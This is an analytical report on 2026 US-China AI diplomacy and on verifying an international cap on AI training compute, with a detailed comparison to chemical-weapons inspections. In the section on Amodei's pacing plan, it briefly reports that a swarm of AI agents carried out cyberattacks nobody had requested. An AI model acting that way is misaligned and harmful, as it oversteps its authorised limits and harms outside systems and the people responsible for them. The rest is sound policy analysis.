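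Trump did not want the September summit in Washington to produce any limits on AI. He said that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments did agree to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general) and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

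The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese State Council's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The difference hardly matters for a discussion forum, but in a treaty, a disagreement over what the two sides had agreed to call something could become a disagreement over what the treaty covered.

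Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported this as part of the plan for the new dialogue. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders then talked for about an hour.

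Trump told NBC afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. The agreement he described goes further than the one in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain what counts as major action or as involvement.

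The Chinese account was even vaguer. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control, and the foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the account described no specific safety mechanism. At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The new American chip restrictions took effect on the day the two leaders met. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quoted Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, as saying that Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

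Nothing in these reports suggests that the number of American or Chinese companies held up an agreement. Trump did not want limits, and neither government was prepared to define the limits it mentioned. The most specific promise concerned military operations, which both governments run themselves. This fits the idea that states find it easier to make promises about their own conduct than about their companies' conduct, but the evidence is weak because it is a single, loosely worded promise that only one side described.

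The incident channel is the part of the year's agreements most likely to depend on companies. AI agents that attack outside systems will often belong to a private developer, and a government cannot warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about. A law requiring companies to report incidents promptly would help. In a state project, the government should learn of incidents sooner, although government staff also hide embarrassing mistakes from their superiors.

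### What companies can offer without a treaty

American AI companies and their employees discussed a slowdown more openly than the US government did. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The employees' petition in July left the slowdown to the US government, although the signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down.

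In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work could keep up. He thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

The plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first on its own. It promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like its own employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei said some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. He left the last step, coordination with authoritarian countries, to governments.

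Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf was sceptical. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks let supervisors in because governments make them. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hope to work there one day, at a much higher salary. Karpf thought the result could resemble Arthur Andersen's failure as Enron's auditor. A rival government has a further problem, because the evaluators report to people in the United States and it has no say in choosing them.

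By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This does not strictly contradict the institute's offer in June, which depended on other developers stopping too. But a government trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour would have had to decide how seriously to take that offer without a treaty to rely on.

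Antitrust law is another obstacle to private agreements in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had good effects. An agreement between AI companies to stop developing and releasing models could easily count as such a deal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compared several versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract to pause together, and somewhere in between if each contracts separately with a shared auditor.

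A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it in advance, notify each other, allow checks and accept penalties for leaving. Felstead pointed out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the chance of years of litigation and triple damages.

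Merging the companies into one state project would remove the antitrust problem, since there would be no competitors left to agree with each other. Felstead preferred a much less drastic solution, in which Congress would require developers to stop when their models reached specified danger levels. Companies that stopped would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The requirement would also cover a developer that had refused to join a voluntary pause. If the United States signed a treaty with the same limits, the statute could implement it domestically, and the companies could stay private.

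## What inspectors would have to watch

A law that caps training runs will reassure a rival only if the rival can tell whether developers are obeying it. Country B would have to find out what millions of chips in country A were doing, whether A's government or private companies owned them. A change of owner would make some parts of that job easier and others harder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. B has to confirm that A's declared computing jobs took place as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that A has no large undeclared data centres. A country that wants to cheat will do it where B is least likely to notice, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. For example, if B would catch 95% of false records but only 20%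 of hidden data centres, A would cheat by building a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A full version of any one layer could cover all four checks. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. The chip features and monitoring devices need much more research, and until that is done a capable state could probably get around them.

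### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheating country may not need one large, suspicious building. Chips are also easier to follow because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML of the Netherlands alone supplies the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. The difficulty of tracking chips depends much more on the number of chipmakers than on the number of AI developers. Huawei designs its own AI chips, so Beijing would also have to let inspectors into Chinese factories.

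Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. In 100 days, a million chips could do more than 30 runs at the example cap of 10^26 operations each. B could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The same researchers had located the data centres for only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although they were looking only for large data centres.

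Sales records and company documents made much of this tracing possible. If A took over its AI companies, B would have fewer owners to ask about, but A could classify the new project's purchases. B might then know less about A's chips than it does now, unless the agreement required A to declare them.

An agreement with a low limit on computing power would cover far more organisations than the frontier developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes that nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach many universities and medium-sized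 companies. The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nationalizing a handful of frontier developers would hardly shorten the list of chip owners such an agreement has to cover.

### Visiting the data centres

In late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, listed 99 large AI data centres that together had enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The table gives the five with the most computing power and, for comparison, a large Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column shows the calculated time for each whole site to reach the example cap, again assuming that training uses 40% of the chips' capacity.

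| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 2.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.5 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 3.8 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 36 |

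These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company announcements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a declaration that A updated once a year would soon be badly out of date.

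The owner of a data centre is often not the company that trains models there. Anthropic uses Amazon's site at New Carlisle and SpaceX's Colossus 1, and OpenAI uses Oracle's site at Abilene. If inspectors found a forbidden run at one of these sites, B would want to know whether the site's owner, the company using it or A's government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would be a sign of complicity. Responsibility would be simpler to determine if a state project owned its data centres, but might not be if it rented them from Oracle.

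Suppose that A declares N sites, that v of them are in breach, and that inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one site in breach is

1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. With 40 sites, one breach and ten visits, the chance is 25%. This assumes that A cannot predict which sites the inspectors will choose, and that they always recognise a breach when they visit one. The answer is the same whether one ministry owns all 40 sites or 40 companies own one each.

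If A moved all the work into eight sites, the inspectors could visit all eight and have two visits left over. This is the best case for the premise that one program has fewer sites to watch. But a takeover alone would not move any chips, and A could order private companies to consolidate their chips without a takeover, as the MIRI draft would. Each of the eight sites would also hold about five times as many chips, so a thorough visit would take longer.

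A could try to make a breach less obvious by splitting a forbidden run across several declared sites. If it used four of the 40 sites, the chance that ten random visits would include at least one of them would rise to 70%. But each site would do only a quarter of the run, and inspectors might not recognise that work as part of a breach.

Occasional visits to Colossus 2 would be of little use because a forbidden run might last only two days. Inspectors would need to be there all the time or have records they could trust.

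### Checking what the chips compute

Colossus 2 can supply about 538 million chip-days of computing a year, and a run at the cap needs only about 0.5% of that. B would therefore have to account for about 99.5% of the site's computing, compared with 84% at a site with 50,000 chips. The difficulty comes from having so much computing in one place, so a national project that concentrated its chips further would make it worse.

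The most precise evidence could come from the chips. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job. Baker and colleagues worry that a state would find a way around it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, so a state might have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

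Inspectors could avoid relying on A's chips by attaching their own devices. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips. A computer that both countries trust could then rerun pieces of a declared training job to check whether the results roughly match. The most thorough taps would require engineers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

Power sensors would be easier to install. B would multiply the energy the chips used by the operations they perform per unit of energy, then compare the result with the work A declared. This efficiency varies, which A could exploit. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of job X or 200 of job Y, while another can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. A declares that each server did 100 units of the job it is bad at. In fact each did 200 units of the job it is good at, so A can show the 200 units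 it declared and keep another 200 secret. B could insist that A assign jobs efficiently, but some error would remain. Baker and colleagues think such sensors are best where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern, but at Colossus 2 an error of half a percent is enough to hide an entire forbidden run.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to avoid much of this accounting at sites that only serve customers. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and severely limit the data that can enter or leave each group. The groups could still answer users' questions, which involve little data, but they could not efficiently train a model together. A group of 128 H100s on its own would need about 62 years to reach the cap. Inspectors would have to check the connections regularly, but they would not need to see any code.

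More developers could mean more work for the people who design these checks. Google uses its own chips, Amazon has another design, and Meta and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's. Inspectors would need to understand how much power each type uses and how its security works. A merger would not help much at first, because the new project would inherit all these chips, but the project might eventually settle on one or two designs.

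*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. The paper makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the agreement also covers. It finds that B could use satellites and spies to learn the broad outline of A's computing, but not to determine reliably what the chips were doing. Verification therefore requires A's cooperation, whoever owns the data centres.

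### Looking for sites missing from the list

Inspectors who visit only declared sites cannot find a breach at a site that A left off the list. B would have to rely on its intelligence agencies or a whistleblower. If the agencies have an independent 20% chance each year of finding a hidden site, their chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%.

Three years may be too long, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run at the cap in about 290 days. If B has the same 20% chance each year of finding the site, there is an 84% chance that A would finish the run first. The 20% is an invented figure, but even if the yearly chance were 50%, A would be more likely than not to finish.

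Koopmanschap and Barten chose 10,000 H100-equivalents as a threshold because satellites can reliably detect data centres above that size. A site that large draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which stand out on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the study behind the threshold, an automated system found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

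Those results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. If a state tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten thought outsiders could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Underground sites would be easier to maintain. A state could put one in a mine with its own power supply and pass off the construction as mining.

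A low compute limit makes forbidden training runs far harder to find. About 290 H100s running for 100 days would reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations. B could not expect to find every cluster of that size from overhead imagery, which helps explain why the draft would require monitoring of even small groups of chips.

Ownership matters more here than it did for random inspections. A company with a secret data centre would have to hide it from A's government, including the officials who give building permits and oversee electricity supplies. A's government could keep foreign aircraft away and falsify the electricity records, whether or not its declared developers were private. If A nationalized its AI companies and declared one project, B would still have to look for a second project.

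### Asking people who might know

Researchers may be the best source of evidence about research that needs very little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support a ban on certain kinds of AI research, from reviewing code to sting operations. It cites a finding that fewer than eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the important algorithmic advances behind two leading models. Nobody knows how to find every cluster that small, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people seem to have the skills for frontier research, so inspectors could talk to many of them.

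Large training projects also involve many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

If 2,000 people know about a breach and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that B hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. A secrecy law that cuts each person's chance to 0.01% would lower this to 18%. Limiting the secret to 200 people would have the same effect, and doing both would lower it to 2%.

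Nobody knows how likely an employee is to report a breach, and people do not decide independently. One colleague's arrest might silence everyone, while one published report might encourage others. The calculation still suggests that a state project could leave B worse off, despite having fewer sites, if the project had stricter secrecy and told fewer people what it was doing. A private company can do classified work under similar rules, so the secrecy matters more than the owner. But a government that runs the project can impose such rules on everyone involved.

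An agreement could offset some of this by making reports safer. Baker and colleagues suggest that A send all relevant staff on regular visits of equal length to a building that B secures, so that managers cannot tell who reported something. Staff could read the parts of A's declaration that concern their own work and say whether they were true. Scher also suggests rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But it is unclear whether a government would let a foreign power offer money and asylum to the staff of its most secret project.

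Interviews can help even when nobody intends to reveal anything, because people who are covering up a breach may contradict one another. These methods will all weaken as AI does more of the research, since fewer people will know what a project is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to report violations themselves. A state could remove that training, but one of the people it needed to do so might report it.

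### Would a forbidden project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about detection. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue against a race to superintelligence and think an agreement to prevent one could work partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, compares technologies by two features. The first is distinguishability, or how easily inspectors can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. The second is integration, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Agreements should work best for technologies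 that are not widely integrated and whose forbidden uses are easy to distinguish from permitted ones.

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general does badly on both counts. They think a superintelligence project would do better because it would need the very largest data centres, and because no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. They also suggest that states keep the computers that train such systems separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

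Katzke and Futerman do not think the checks have to be very reliable. In their illustrative game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If country B thinks country A will hold back with probability p, B expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could leave other countries at its owner's mercy. If B valued that outcome at −20, it would need to be about 72% sure that A would hold back, and the checks would have to be much more reliable.

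The claim about the largest data centres is partly right. Inspectors could easily distinguish a frontier training run from a hospital's scheduling software or a small firm's chatbot, but it would be much harder to distinguish it from a company training its next commercial model, which uses the same chips in the same buildings. A 100-day run at the cap would use only about 2% of Colossus 2's capacity.

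Better algorithms weaken the claim further. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days now, it would need about 9,700 after one year, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find, and about 1,100 after three. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, it would need about 800 after two years. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make an agreement harder to check.

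Two things could slow this down. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier still need a lot of computing power to test them. An agreement could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, as the MIRI draft does. Without such restrictions, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies mainly to a country that keeps needing the largest data centres because it is trying to stay ahead of everyone else. A country that cheats while its rivals obey a cap can make do with much less computing power.

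A national project could improve distinguishability if A did all its frontier training at a few dedicated sites and limited its other data centres to serving customers. Any large training run elsewhere would then be a breach, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. A could impose the same division on private companies by law. But a state project's dedicated sites would be more likely to do military work as well, so A would have more reason to keep inspectors out.

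## Chemical weapons inspections in private industry

Chemical inspectors have long had trouble telling civilian production from weapons production, because many ordinary factories could also make ingredients for weapons. Private companies own most of those factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens the factories to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By August 2025, they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Only four countries remained outside the treaty.

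### How a company's records reach The Hague

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, most of which were developed as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals could be used to make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and companies do not produce them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals could also be used to make weapons, but industry produces them in bulk for ordinary purposes.

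The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires a country to declare some plants regardless of whether they handle anything on the treaty's lists of chemicals. These plants make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of some more sensitive kinds. They are called "other chemical production facilities", and they make up most of the plants on the OPCW's list. Countries must declare them because of what their equipment could do, much as an AI agreement might cover a data centre that only serves customers.

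A company reports to its own government and has no direct duty to the OPCW. Every member country has a national authority, an office that collects the reports and deals with the inspectors. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority contacts about 350 organisations a year and runs a secure online database for their reports. A 1996 law requires companies, universities and individuals who work with the relevant chemicals to supply information and let inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals also needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025.

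The government combines these returns into a national declaration. It must report on the past year within 90 days of the year's end, and on planned work with listed chemicals before the next year starts. The OPCW (2025) found that 26 of the 102 countries that declared past activities in 2024 missed the deadline.

The exporting and importing countries both report each international chemical shipment, so the OPCW can compare their figures. An AI agreement could treat international chip sales the same way. But of 807 chemical shipments large enough to need declaring, 567, or about 70%, showed discrepancies. Few of these discrepancies can have come from attempts to build a weapon. If honest companies and customs offices kept chip records this badly, a rival would struggle to tell missing chips from record-keeping errors.

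Governments can also be slow to pass the rules their companies must follow. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) dates the first version of the American industry rules to 30 December 1999. British companies had received several inspections by then. The American government had not yet told its companies what to report, so they were not refusing to cooperate.

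### Choosing a plant and visiting it

At the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were large enough for inspection. The table shows the OPCW's figures for that year. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the average number of inspectors multiplied by the days they spent.

| Type of facility | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
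|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 11 |

The OPCW carried out another 200 industry inspections in 2025, in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would return it to its yearly number from before the pandemic. The OPCW's head warned in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that travel costs and worsening security might prevent the organization from completing the 2026 plan. In November, Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues.

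The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 plants according to the risk they pose. For Schedule 3 and other plants, a computer makes a weighted random selection that spreads visits across countries. The treaty limits how many of these visits a country can receive each year to three plus 5% of the number of such plants it has declared, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants can therefore receive up to eight visits, and one with 340 or more can receive up to 20. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention recorded 20 in both 2014 and 2017.

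This limit favours countries with large industries. In a country with 1,000 plants, inspectors could visit no more than 2% of them each year. Under a similar formula for data centres, inspectors would visit the smallest share of sites in the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most.

Even without the limit, inspectors rarely visit ordinary plants. They reached about 3% of them in 2024. If each plant had an independent 3% chance of a visit every year, it would have a 26% chance of at least one visit in ten years. That risk may be enough to discourage a company from turning a declared factory into a weapons plant, since it would need to hide the change for years, but it would hardly discourage someone whose forbidden training run took two days.

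The OPCW gives a government 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours at a Schedule 3 or other plant. The national authority tells the company and sends escorts. Governments can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW first proposes them, but they cannot object to the team for an inspection that has already been announced. With five days' notice, a company could tidy up its paperwork, but it probably could not rebuild a production line and remove every trace of what it made. An AI company could stop a training job and move the model elsewhere in much less time, although it could not easily move 50,000 chips.

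When the team arrives, plant staff explain what they make and how the site works. The inspectors then walk round the declared plant and compare the equipment and records with the declaration. They also look for signs of undeclared listed chemicals, particularly those on Schedule 1. A Schedule 2 inspection can last up to 96 hours, while the others must normally finish within 24. Inspectors rarely take samples from private plants. They did so on six of the 200 visits in 2024 and on none in 2021 or 2022.

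### Keeping trade secrets

Under the treaty's managed access rules, a plant can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present, so inspectors do not learn what else it contains. In a sensitive building, inspectors may choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host refuses access to something that matters for compliance, it must make a reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

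These methods work best when inspectors need to answer a narrow question. They can test whether a listed chemical is present without learning what makes a company's product better than its competitor's. The equivalent at a data centre would be a test that measured the size of a training run without revealing anything about the model. Power readings can give only a rough estimate of that size.

The treaty also protects the information inspectors collect. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, its confidentiality annex is as legally binding as its main articles. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission can hear disputes about leaks. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, and the organisation's annual report still refers to it only as "a State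 Party".

Before leaving, the inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the host. They have ten days to write a final report, which contains only facts relevant to compliance. The government can add comments, and the report and comments go to the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains uncertain, the director-general asks the government to explain it and can take the matter to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member countries. The company does not answer to the OPCW at any point in this process.

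None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with a formal uncertainty about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Inspectors found that three plants were not eligible for inspection and had only appeared to be because of errors in their declarations. The results suggest that private companies cooperate but often make mistakes in their declarations. They are much weaker evidence that nobody is cheating, since a company or government would presumably not declare a secret weapons plant.

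Some of these inspections take place at government laboratories, which allows a rough comparison with private industry. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, three at industrial plants and two at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. The two at Porton Down covered a small Schedule 1 facility and a site for storing and destroying old chemical weapons. The British authority reported that all five ended without unresolved issues. Whether a site is publicly or privately owned does not seem to matter much when the government has agreed to show it.

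### The inspection that nobody has requested

A member country that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at an undeclared private site. The accused government gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the suspected site, and they can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. Managed access applies here too. The treaty gives the accused government no right to refuse, although US law gives the president the power to do so. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours.

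The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, but by late 2025 no country had ever requested one, even though governments have accused both Syria and Russia of keeping secret chemical programs.

The OPCW does not give a reason, but the incentives against requesting an inspection are fairly clear. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim it was cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. If the Council judges a request abusive, it can consider making the requesting country pay. Governments also have less confrontational options, such as privately asking for an explanation. The long disuse has probably made them more reluctant, because the first request would now be a very serious accusation.

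Some governments may still have avoided cheating because they feared a challenge inspection, though nobody can measure that effect. Even so, two AI rivals should be wary of relying on a procedure that requires one to accuse the other publicly. Routine visits are easier politically because they do not imply wrongdoing.

Private ownership might even make a challenge inspection less awkward. If country B asked to inspect a company in country A, A's government could say that it also wanted to know what the company was doing, whereas if B asked to inspect A's national project, it would be accusing the government itself.

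### Why the chemical industry agreed

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva, mainly during the 1980s and early 1990s, and opened it for signature in January 1993. American chemical companies took part long before they had to admit any inspectors. Their top priorities were protecting trade secrets and keeping the burden reasonable, and they helped write the rules on both, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. The federation was campaigning for the Senate to ratify the treaty, so it had a reason to emphasise industry support.

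The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, also helped test the procedures by taking part in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. Other countries held trials too. A record of the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty, lists an Australian paper from February 1992 on a trial at a Schedule 3 or similar plant, along with a survey of Australia's chemical industry. Trials let companies find out which questions exposed their secrets while negotiators could still change the rules.

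By the 1997 ratification debate, the association had supported the treaty for more than a decade. Its 193 member companies had over 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* also listed the trade associations for drug and biotechnology companies among the supporters, and estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies.

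Companies had commercial reasons to support the treaty. Its members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated the possible loss at about $600 million a year. The companies also did not want the public to associate their ordinary business with chemical weapons. An AI agreement could offer a similar trade incentive by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that did not join.

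The industry's consent has limits. ICCA, the international association of chemical industry bodies, thinks the OPCW should connect its work on chemical safety more clearly to its duties under the treaty. ICCA worries that some of this work implies the industry is fundamentally unsafe. AI companies would probably want a similar assurance that inspectors checking compliance with a training cap would not end up regulating their products.

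### The collapse of the biological protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not create an inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, its members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add one. The draft combined annual declarations with routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches, and borrowed many ideas from the chemical treaty. On 25 July 2001 the United States withdrew its support and the negotiations collapsed. NTI, a nonprofit group that works on weapons of mass destruction, notes that the convention still has no formal verification regime.

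According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American officials argued that the protocol would miss some cheaters and put both biodefence programs and private companies at risk. Most other governments disagreed and thought the draft could protect legitimate secrets. BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (November 2001) also reported American concerns about how well biological defences would work and how exposed companies would be.

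The companies had secrets to lose, since a drug manufacturer may depend on a strain of microbe that took years to develop and that a competitor could grow from a small sample. In 1994 the State Department arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer facility as part of an exchange on biological weapons. It handled the visit badly, which made the companies more suspicious of inspections. The trial inspections had almost the opposite effect on the chemical industry.

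Even so, PhRMA, the drug companies' American trade association, supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected breaches. It objected to routine visits because it did not think their value justified the risk to confidential information. The industry also wanted strong managed access, which weakened the proposed inspections and gave officials another reason to doubt that they would catch anyone. The companies contributed to the protocol's collapse partly by asking for such protections.

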